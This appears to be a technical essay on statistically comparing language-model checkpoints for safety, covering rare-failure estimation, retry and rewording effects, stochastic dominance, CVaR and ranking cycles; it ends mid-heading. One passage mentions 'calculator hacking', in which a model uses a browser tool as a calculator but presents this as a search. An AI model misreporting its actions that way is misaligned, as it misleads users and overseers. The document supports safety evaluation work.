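A developer who wants to know how many times safer A is than B can't divide by a failure rate of zero. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, handle this by adding half a failure to each count:

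$$\text{smoothed rate} = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1}.$$

This gives 0.17% for A and 0.83% for B, so B's rate appears five times as high. But A's figure comes entirely from the added half failure. If A had produced 100 clean responses instead of 300, its smoothed rate would have been 0.50% and the ratio would have been 1.7, without any change in A's behaviour.

### Failures concentrated on a few prompts

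Now suppose all failures are equally severe. A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while B fails 0.5% of the time on every prompt. B has the lower mean failure rate, 0.5% against 1%, but A has the lower failure probability on 99% of prompts.

Comparing single responses instead puts B slightly ahead. The two checkpoints tie on 98.5% of prompts, and A wins with probability 0.4975 when ties are split evenly. A developer who uses the probability rule therefore has to decide whether to compare prompts or responses.

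More tries per prompt also make B look worse relative to A, because B eventually fails on every prompt while A keeps failing on the same ones.

| Tries per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure, A | Prompts with at least one failure, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.3% |

If each user asks once and accepts the answer, B produces half as many harmful responses as A. If attackers can keep retrying, B is far worse, because about 140 tries at each request will get a harmful response to half of them. A's failures are easier to find and block, since the same prompts fail every time. But an attacker who finds one of these prompts before the developer does can share it, and it will work for everyone.

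Concentration also affects how much a developer can conclude from a clean test. Suppose the developer collects 300 responses by trying 30 prompts ten times each. A has a 74% chance of a clean test, because the 30 prompts may include none of the bad ones. With 300 different prompts, that chance drops to 5%. B's chance is 22% in both cases. If failures may be concentrated, the developer should use a new prompt for each response and count prompts rather than responses when applying the rule of three.

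Real failures can be highly concentrated, at least in arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several grade-school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In three combinations of model and problem, a single value of one variable accounted for 81–86% of all errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on a problem about sugar and water mostly when the water's share of the ratio was 1, which led it to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. Taking a majority vote over several answers concentrated the errors further, because voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes every time.

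The same work shows that a benchmark can miss large differences in failure rates when every model does well. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.061% versus 0.025%). Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates with up to 156 times fewer responses than random testing would need, by learning which versions of a problem cause errors and testing those more often. They left out combinations with too few failures to measure, and harmful responses may be less concentrated than errors in arithmetic.

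### Repeated sampling of harmful requests

Harmful responses can be much more widespread than one response per request suggests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any tricks to get past the models' safeguards. They collected one response to each request at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

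| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try. With more samples, Llama at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more. This would happen if Qwen's failures were more concentrated, as A's are in the example above, although other patterns could also produce it. The two columns use different temperatures, so the number of tries doesn't explain the whole gap between them. However, the share of requests with a harmful response rose steadily as Angell and colleagues drew more samples at temperature 1.

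These shares count the requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries, so they can be much higher than the average failure rate. If Llama had given exactly one harmful response to each request in its 74.0%, its average failure rate would be below 0.01%. The share after 10,000 tries is useful if the developer worries about persistent attackers or software that sends the same request repeatedly. The average rate matters more for people who ask once.

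Judge errors also accumulate over many tries. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged response after 10,000 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful response. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B's responses, since it flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may affect their estimates. The probability rule's tolerance for outliers doesn't help with this metric, because one false alarm is enough to change the result for a whole request.

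Rewording a request, like retrying it, can lead to a rare failure. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A checkpoint that looks safe on a benchmark may therefore be safe only with the benchmark's wordings. Testing several wordings of each request would give the developer a better idea of the risk than testing the same wording many times.

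### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that random testing is uninformative when the probability of a failure is much smaller than one divided by the number of tests. The measured rate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Even very large tests can miss rare failures. Before a release, OpenAI can take real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5, but the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing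 in a simulation of 1 million.

More data wouldn't remove every error in these predictions. Williams and colleagues predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

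Developers can measure rarer failures by deliberately making them more common. In importance sampling, the developer draws responses from an altered, less safe version of the model, then weights each failure down by how much likelier the alteration made it. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their version on events as rare as one in a billion. Events this rare could matter because, they suggest, more than a billion people may come to run AI agents at the same time, and a single action, such as deleting a company's database, can be catastrophic.

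Importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. If the altered model rarely produces a type of failure that the original model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that estimators can collapse to zero or be systematically biased, and that underestimating a danger may do much more harm than overestimating it. The estimates can also be imprecise. When Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, using 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to rank two neighbouring checkpoints whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

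Another approach is to extrapolate from the test queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour, even if no response in the test showed it. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Because the highest values lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the top ten and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

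They tested this with queries that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the tendency to overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

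The highest-risk query isn't the only concern. If query $i$ produces a harmful response with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful response among $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it could be high even when every individual probability was low.

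Later work found that the forecast is sometimes too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split its error into several parts. Noise in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up, which fits the overestimates that Jones and colleagues observed. But the forecast comes out too low if the model's tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or if users send a rare kind of dangerous prompt that is missing from the test. An earlier summary of this research, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described overestimation as typical. On real user prompts marked as toxic, however, the forecast for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

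The main difficulty for a developer comparing checkpoints is that this error depends on the shape of each model's tail. If A's tail is heavier than B's, the forecast may underestimate A's worst case by more and rank A as safer when it isn't. Schwarzer and Niekum note that safety training can lower all of a model's risk scores by the same factor without changing the tail's shape, so a checkpoint can become safer while its forecast stays just as unreliable. They suggest training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate, though this produces a new checkpoint that also needs testing. In their two main experiments, the training reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

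## Rules that take account of the tail

The response-level probability does not reflect the size of each loss. A developer can instead compare the checkpoints' whole score distributions, average only the scores of the worst responses, or set a limit on severe failures.

### First-order and second-order dominance

Checkpoint A first-order stochastically dominates B if A is at least as likely as B to exceed every possible score level $t$:

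$$\Pr(A > t) \ge \Pr(B > t) \text{ for every } t.$$

We can check for dominance in data by taking the same number of scores from each checkpoint and sorting both lists from worst to best. Checkpoint A dominates checkpoint B if A's score is at least as high at every position. Anyone who prefers higher scores then does at least as well with A, however much they value each extra point.

Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy than first-order dominance, which implies it. A has second-order dominance over B if, for every fraction $p$, the average score over A's worst fraction $p of responses is at least as high as the average over B's. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) explains that every risk-averse person, meaning someone to whom an extra point matters more when the score is low, then prefers A. Setting $p$ to 100% shows that both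 kinds of dominance imply that A's mean is at least as high as B's.

Probabilistic dominance has a similar name but is a different idea, based on how often A's score beats B's. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (Ghosh and Nanda, 2021) calls the version with a threshold of one half stochastic precedence, and *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) calls it statistical preference. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Van der Laag and colleagues, for example, list Teich's 2001 method as a comparison of cumulative distributions, although it is a form of probabilistic dominance.

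If A first-order dominates B and the two checkpoints' scores are drawn independently, A wins at least as often as it loses. Two independent draws from B's distribution are equally likely to win. Replacing one of them with a draw from A cannot make it less likely to win or more likely to lose.

An option can win more often than another, or have a higher mean, without dominating it. In an example from Ghosh and Nanda, a gambler can take 999 points for certain or toss a coin that gives 1,000 points with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The coin wins 60% of the time, but its mean is 600 points, which is lower than the certain 999. Neither option dominates, because the coin is more likely to give over 999 points and less likely to give over 500.

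All these rules agree when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because accuracy then determines the whole score distribution. Stochastic dominance adds information beyond the mean only when scores have more than two levels, such as grades of severity.

In the one-in-1,000 example, A causes a loss of 1,000 on one response in 1,000, and B causes a loss of 0.5 on every response. Neither first-order dominates the other, because A is more likely than B to cause no loss but also more likely to cause a very large one. But B second-order dominates A, because A's average loss over its worst responses is at least 1, whatever fraction of responses is counted, while B's is always 0.5. Every risk-averse developer should therefore choose B.

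### Paired responses

First-order dominance no longer guarantees a good chance of winning when both checkpoints answer the same prompts. Suppose there are six equally common prompts.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A's score | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A's sorted scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, so A dominates B. But A beats B on only one prompt in six. If we draw the prompts separately for each checkpoint, A wins 16 of the 36 combinations, loses 15 and ties 5. Ghosh and Nanda adapt a continuous example from Blyth in which the dominant option's chance of winning can be as small as we like.

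The dominance verdict makes sense if all six prompts matter equally, because A then serves the users as a group at least as well as B does. But it doesn't account for which users gain or lose. If B is already in use and each prompt stands for a different customer, switching to A would give five of the six customers worse answers.

### Almost dominance

Real score distributions usually cross somewhere. For A to first-order dominate B in a test of equal size, A's worst response has to be at least as good as B's worst, so a single bad response can overturn the verdict. Statisticians therefore measure how far a checkpoint falls short of dominance. Let $Q_A(p)$ be the score that marks off A's worst fraction $p$ of responses. The violation ratio is

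$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_B(p)-Q_A(p),\,0\big)^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_A(p)-Q_B(p)\big)^2\,dp}.$$

The numerator includes only the positions where B is ahead. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. If the ratio is below a chosen threshold, A almost dominates B. Nitsure and colleagues used thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. For second-order dominance, they replace each $Q(p)$ with its running total, starting from the worst response.

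The two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose B's loss is 5 on every response instead of 0.5, so A now has the better mean loss, 1 against 5. In the first-order version, the violation ratio for B dominating A is 0.025, because squaring the gap of 995 points gives A's rare disasters nearly all the weight. In the second-order version, the ratio for A dominating B is 0.015, because the running totals end at a loss of 1 for A and 5 for B. Both ratios meet even the strictest of the three thresholds, so each checkpoint almost dominates the other under one of the versions.

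A developer using the first-order ratio with a threshold of one half would keep choosing B until its constant loss reached about 31, which is 31 times A's mean loss. Few developers would make that trade-off deliberately. The squared gap is one possible measure of severity, and it weights extreme losses much more heavily than the mean does.

Noise in the scores can also create dominance. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that adding the same independent noise to both options preserves any dominance between them, but also that enough noise of a suitable kind makes the option with the higher mean dominate even if the original distributions cross. If a judge's scoring errors are large, dominance between the measured scores is therefore weak evidence that the dominating checkpoint's tail is no worse.

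### Dominance on several metrics

With two or more metrics, first-order dominance splits into a weak and a strong version. Weak dominance compares the probability that all of a checkpoint's scores fall at or below given levels. A weakly dominates B if this probability is never higher for A:

$$\Pr(A_1 \le t_1, \dots, A_d \le t_d) \le \Pr(B_1 \le t_1, \dots, B_d \le t_d) \text{ for all } t_1,\dots,t_d.$$

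Strong dominance requires A to have at least as high an expected value as B under every way of valuing the scores in which a higher score is never worse. With a single metric, the two definitions are equivalent.

Van der Laag and colleagues distinguish weak from strong dominance with the same two-point example on which the per-metric rule failed. One candidate scores (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chances, and the other scores (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chances. The first candidate weakly dominates the second because it never scores 0 on both metrics, while the second does so half the time. For every other pair of levels, the two candidates are equally likely to score at or below those levels on both metrics. But the first candidate does not strongly dominate the second, because it never scores 1 on both metrics.

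If the metrics are helpfulness and harmlessness, weak dominance would favour a checkpoint whose responses are all either useless or harmful. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) also warns that dominance between joint distributions does not guarantee higher expected utility with several objectives. This problem does not arise if each checkpoint's scores are independent across metrics, but helpfulness and harmlessness scores rarely are.

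### Tests on language models

Nitsure and colleagues avoid the multivariate problem by reducing each response to one number. They replace every score with its percentile among all the models' scores on that metric, then take a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. They consider one model less risky than another if its distribution of these means has second-order dominance over the other's.

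They first compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics of how well a response matched the expected one. Flan-T5 ranked last or close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, regardless of the margin. The dominance ranking agreed fairly well with one based on ChatGPT's assessments (a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75), whereas the win-rate ranking did not. However, the ChatGPT ranking also used second-order dominance, which gave the dominance method an advantage in this comparison.

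The second test measured toxicity. Five open models each generated ten continuations per prompt for about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, or roughly 200,000 continuations per model, and a classifier scored them on six measures. MPT-30B ranked best and Llama 2 70B worst. On the combined prompts, second-order dominance, which gives more weight to the tail, produced the same ranking as first-order dominance.

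Percentiles put different metrics on a common scale, but they discard the size of a disaster. In the one-in-1,000 example, A's disastrous responses would fall at about the 0.05th percentile of the pooled scores, B's responses at the 50th, and A's harmless responses at the 100th. A's average percentile would be 99.9 and B's about 50, and A would almost dominate B by a wide margin, even in the second-order test. The method would select A, although its mean loss is twice B's, and would still do so if each disaster were a million times worse.

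*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) keeps the metrics separate. Its test uses another definition of strong dominance, under which A strongly dominates B if we can match their score distributions so that A is at least as good on every metric in every match. Matched scores need not come from the same prompt. Optimal transport, a method for matching distributions, finds the matching that minimizes A's total shortfall. Dividing that shortfall by the total difference gives a violation ratio, and a bootstrap estimates its uncertainty.

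Exact optimal transport needs a lot of data because its estimation error generally shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ responses and $d$ metrics. With nine metrics, halving the error would take 512 times as many responses. Rioux and colleagues add a smoothing term, which makes the error shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ but slightly changes the quantity being estimated. Their method adds up the shortfalls on all metrics, so changing a metric's unit changes its weight.

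They tested the method on the same 12 models, with nine metrics and between 100 and 5,000 responses per model. Its ranking agreed more closely with the ChatGPT ranking than the rankings from two methods that first combined the metrics. They attribute this to the method's use of the dependence between metrics. The ChatGPT ranking again came from a dominance test, and agreement with it provides little information about rare failures, which a test of 5,000 responses can easily miss.

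*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that compares classifiers over several data sets and metrics at once by solving linear programs. Ma and Liu (2025) develop tests of multivariate dominance based on center-outward quantiles, which van der Laag and colleagues also use.

### Dominance from the centre outwards

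Van der Laag and colleagues call their rule $q$-dominance. It assigns each of a checkpoint's score vectors to a point on a fixed grid inside a ball so as to minimize the total squared distance. Typical vectors land near the centre and extreme ones near the edge. Checkpoint A $q$-dominates checkpoint B if, at every grid point out to radius $q$, A's vector is at least as good as B's on every metric. If this holds for every $q$ below 1, A strongly dominates B.

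They used the rule to compare seven tuners, programs that search for good training settings, on 25 problems with two to four objectives. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates. ParEGO had the best average rank by hypervolume and MIES had the best by q-dominance, although the differences among the leading tuners were not significant by q-dominance. On one problem, ParEGO and MIES had almost identical average hypervolume results, 0.0399 and 0.0400, but MIES had an average q-dominance rank of 1.97 and ParEGO 3.11. MIES had a better chance of very good results and a slightly higher risk of bad ones.

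In a second experiment, Van der Laag and colleagues built q-dominance into the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II and compared it with selection by mean values. They added noise to the inputs of five ZDT problems and evaluated each candidate 64 times. Over 20 runs with a population of 20, q-dominance converged faster on every problem except ZDT4, where no method came close to the true front. They present these results as an illustration of the theory and compare the method only with simple baselines.

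The relaxed version has a serious weakness for safety because, with $q$ at 0.99, it ignores the outermost 1% of each distribution, where rare disasters lie. Under the bound given for this version, A's expected value can still be lower than B's by up to $1-q$ times the range of possible values. If losses run from 0 to 1,000, that is 10 points, far more than the half-point difference between the mean losses in the one-in-1,000 example.

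### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, where the developer chooses what fraction of cases to include, often 5%. The developer then prefers the checkpoint with the lower CVaR. Second-order dominance is equivalent to having a CVaR that is no higher at every fraction. Using a single fraction is less general, but it allows the developer to rank any two checkpoints.

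| Worst fraction of responses | A's average loss | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 |

B has the lower CVaR at every fraction and the lower true mean loss. If A's rare loss were 400, A would have the lower mean loss, at 0.4, but the higher CVaR at 5%, at 8. A developer who uses CVaR is willing to accept more harm on average to reduce extreme harm.

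A percentile is a poor substitute. A's 99th-percentile loss is 0, because its disasters are too rare to reach the 99th percentile.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained models that the mean and CVaR rank differently. Their training method assigns a weight to each quantile of the harm cost. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst quantiles gives CVaR. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and compared the results with Safe RLHF, an existing method that limits average harm.

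The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than the Safe RLHF version but a higher average cost. The cost model, which had also guided the training, classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, against 93% for the Safe RLHF version, but the CVaR version's responses were less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between training seeds.

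CVaR often leads to the same choice as the mean. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported both measures. Only one of the 55 pairs of models changes order between the two, although they stress how much the averages hide. In that pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR at 5% (3.78 against 3.50). Relative differences between models were larger for the mean (about 14-fold) than for CVaR (fivefold).

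### What CVaR requires

CVaR gives the tail more weight, but estimating it still takes enough data from the tail. In a test with 300 responses, A's measured CVaR and mean are both usually 0, and the rule selects A. To estimate the CVaR to within about 10%, the developer would need to observe around 100 failures, which would take around 100,000 responses. Estimating the mean with the same relative precision would take just as many, since A's CVaR is 20 times its mean.

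The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used can reduce the number of samples needed to evaluate single responses. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) covers workflows in which each run takes several model calls. Sampling complete runs uses most of the queries on steps that have little to do with the rare error. The method starts with a uniform pilot, estimates how strongly uncertainty about each step affects the CVaR, and sends more queries to the steps with the largest effect. It still spreads some queries evenly, which offers some protection if the pilot missed a failure.

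CVaR also needs a severity scale. Abhishek and colleagues had three language models score each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, then converted each combined score $h$ into a risk of $-\log(1-h)$. On this scale, going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much risk as going from 0 to 0.9. The choice of scale largely determines how heavy the tail looks, though this one may be reasonable. Abhishek and colleagues state that the scores rank risks and don't measure the probability of real harm.

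With several metrics, the developer must also decide whether to combine them before or after calculating CVaR. Unlike for the mean, the order matters for CVaR even if the composite is a weighted average, so Tu and colleagues' advice on this choice applies here too. In the two-point example, both candidates average 0 over their worst half on each metric. Averaging the two metrics within each response first gives the candidate that scores (0, 1) or (1, 0) a constant 0.5, while the other gets 0 in its worst half. Combining first therefore shows which candidate sometimes fails on both metrics at once.

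### Hard limits

A hard limit on the failure rate can count only severe failures. In the one-in-1,000 example, a limit of one severe failure in 10,000 responses excludes A and allows B. The developer has to decide which failures count as severe, but not whether one severe failure is as bad as 1,000 mild ones or 10,000.

The limit is useful only if it is strict enough. At one in 500, A would pass, and the developer would need another rule to choose between A and B. A limit on severe failures also takes no account of how much loss mild failures cause. If B's loss were 5 on every response, the stricter limit would still exclude A, even though A's mean loss would be a fifth of B's.

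Showing that a checkpoint meets a strict limit on severe failures takes a large test. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 responses without a severe failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Checkpoint A would almost certainly fail, but many acceptable checkpoints would often fail too. A checkpoint with a true rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, would pass 22% of the time. Allowing one failure would raise that chance to 31% but require about 47,000 responses. A developer who wants to avoid rejecting good checkpoints therefore has to test far more responses or accept weaker evidence.

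A limit on a failure rate is also a limit on a percentile. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that controls the tail of the harm distribution instead of its average. Its evaluation uses a classifier to estimate the probability of harm in responses to 700 harmful prompts, and counts a response as harmful if the estimate exceeds 0.4. Requiring at most 5% harmful responses is the same as requiring the 95th percentile of these estimates to be no higher than 0.4. The evaluation reports percentiles up to the 99th, which responses to only seven of the prompts exceed, and 700 prompts are too few to show that a model meets a limit of one harmful response in 10,000.

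Developers can also put the limit on CVaR, as Abhishek and colleagues suggest. In their results, a limit of 4.0 would admit five of the 11 models, and a limit of 3.8 would admit only three. The data don't show which limit is right, so someone has to decide how much severe harm is acceptable, preferably before seeing which checkpoints would pass.

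## Ranking three or more checkpoints

Several checkpoints may meet a safety limit, and the developer still has to choose one. Comparing them two at a time gives a probability for each pair, but these probabilities may not produce a ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

### A cycle on one metric

*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three-sided dice. Suppose three checkpoints each have three equally likely scores.

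| Checkpoint | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

There are nine ways to pair a score from A with a score from B. A wins five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1 and its 9 beats all three of B's scores. B wins five of nine against C, because its 6 beats the 3 and the 5, and its 8 beats all three of C's scores. C wins five of nine against A, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4.

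At a threshold of one half, the probability rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, while the mean rule gives a three-way tie. The mean rule can never produce a cycle, because it gives each checkpoint a single number. The cycle is a practical problem for a developer who keeps only the best checkpoint so far, because the final choice depends on the order of the comparisons. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C are compared first, B wins and then loses to A.

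Hazła and colleagues also found that three random dice with many faces and equal averages form a cycle about a quarter of the time if the faces come from a uniform distribution. For other continuous distributions that meet mild conditions, the chance of a cycle tends to zero as the number of faces grows.

### How strong a cycle can be

*Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces the paradox to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. Trybuła later worked out how large the probabilities in a cycle can be. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, state the condition for three independent scores without ties. If $x$ is the smallest of the three winning probabilities, and $y$ and $z$ are the others, a cycle requires

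$$x + yz \le 1.$$

Since $y$ and $z$ are both at least $x$, we have $x + x^2 \le 1$, so $x$ is at most $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 0.618.

Three checkpoints can reach this limit. Suppose B always scores 3, A scores 4 with probability 0.618 and 1 otherwise, and C scores 2 with probability 0.618 and 5 otherwise. A beats B with probability 0.618, and B beats C with the same probability. C beats A if C scores 5, or if C scores 2 and A scores 1, so the probability is 0.382 + 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.618. The means are 2.85 for A, 3 for B and 3.15 for C, so the mean rule ranks them C, B, A.

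In a longer cycle, the lowest of the probabilities that each checkpoint beats the next can be higher. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, found how high it can be for independent scores and for scores that may depend on one another.

| Checkpoints in the cycle | Independent scores | Dependent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.800 |
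| 6 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.900 |
| Any number | below 0.75 | below 1 |

A threshold of 0.75 therefore rules out cycles among any number of checkpoints when their scores on one metric are independent. The threshold of 0.7 that Khosravi and colleagues used would allow cycles of six or more checkpoints. Splitting ties evenly doesn't change these limits, because it has the same effect as breaking ties by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

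Ruling out cycles still doesn't guarantee a complete ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.75, Trybuła's condition implies only that A beats C with probability at least 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A and C could then count as equal even though A ranks above B and B ranks above C.

Scores are dependent when the checkpoints answer the same prompts. On any one prompt, A can't score above B, B above C and C above A, so at least one comparison in the cycle fails on each prompt. In a cycle of $n$ checkpoints, at least one comparison therefore holds on at most $(n-1)/n$ of the prompts. Four checkpoints reach this limit of 0.75 on four equally common prompts if A scores 4, 3, 2, 1; B scores 3, 2, 1, 4; C scores 2, 1, 4, 3; and D scores 1, 4, 3, 2. For the 31 checkpoints that Chang and colleagues saved in some runs, ruling out every cycle would require a threshold above 30/31,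 or about 0.968.

These cycles mainly affect response-level probabilities. Gaussian errors are a good approximation for averages over large tests, and with them a checkpoint has a probability above one half of winning only if its mean is higher, so a single metric can't produce a cycle. The joint rule then can't produce one across several metrics either, because a joint win implies a win on each metric at the same threshold, and a joint cycle would therefore require a cycle on every metric.

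### Cycles from undecided metrics

The per-metric rule can cycle even with Gaussian errors, because it treats an undecided metric as a draw. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, the difference between any two scores on a metric has a standard deviation of 2, and three checkpoints have the following mean scores.

| Checkpoint | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
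| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A leads B by 2 points on the first metric, so the probability that A is better on that metric is Φ(2/2), or 0.84. B leads A by 1 point on each of the other two, but the probability that B is better is only Φ(1/2), or 0.69, on each, so both count as draws and A wins. In the same way, B beats C because of its lead on the second metric, and C beats A because of its lead on the third.

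No checkpoint is undominated, so the Pareto front is empty. It is empty only at intermediate thresholds.

| Threshold | Verdict on each pair | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | incomparable | A, B, C |
| 0.75 | each checkpoint beats the next | empty |
| 0.85 | draw on every metric | A, B, C |

More testing could also end the cycle. If the measured gaps stayed the same, about 1.8 times as much data would turn the 1-point deficits into losses and make all three checkpoints incomparable. Alternatively, the developer could require the winner to have a probability of at least one half on every metric. With Gaussian errors, the winner would then have at least as high a mean on every metric, which makes a cycle impossible.

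Three checkpoints with independent Gaussian errors can form such a cycle only if they are compared on at least three metrics. The gaps on each metric add up to zero around the cycle, so clear wins in two comparisons would mean a clear loss in the third. Each metric can therefore have only one clear win, and the cycle needs three. A developer who compares only accuracy and failure rate cannot get a cycle, but one who adds the over-refusal rate can.

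Database researchers found the same problem with *k*-dominance, in which one item beats another if it is at least as good on *k* of the attributes and strictly better on at least one. *K-Dominant Skyline Join Queries* (2017) notes that this relation can be cyclic. *A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017) adds that the front can be empty and a program can't immediately discard a beaten item, because that item may be needed to rule out others. A developer using the per-metric rule should likewise compare every pair of checkpoints before eliminating any.

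Other ways of combining metrics can produce stronger cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that with a majority vote over three independent attributes, the probabilities in a cycle can be arbitrarily close to 1.

### How large the front becomes

The front is rarely empty and is more likely to contain too many checkpoints. Allmendinger and colleagues drew random groups of ten candidates with roughly independent objectives. About 30% of the candidates were undominated with two objectives, 50% with three, more than 70% with four and more than 90% with six. If 31 checkpoints had independent metrics, we would expect about four on the front with two metrics and nine with three. The front would be smaller if the metrics were positively correlated.

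Those figures come from comparing exact values. Under the joint rule, raising the threshold can only remove dominance verdicts, so the front grows or stays the same. In the running example, A beats B on both metrics with probability 0.66, so the front contains only A at a threshold of 0.65 but both checkpoints at 0.75. Under the per-metric rule, a higher threshold can also shrink the front, as the previous example showed.

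### Counting wins

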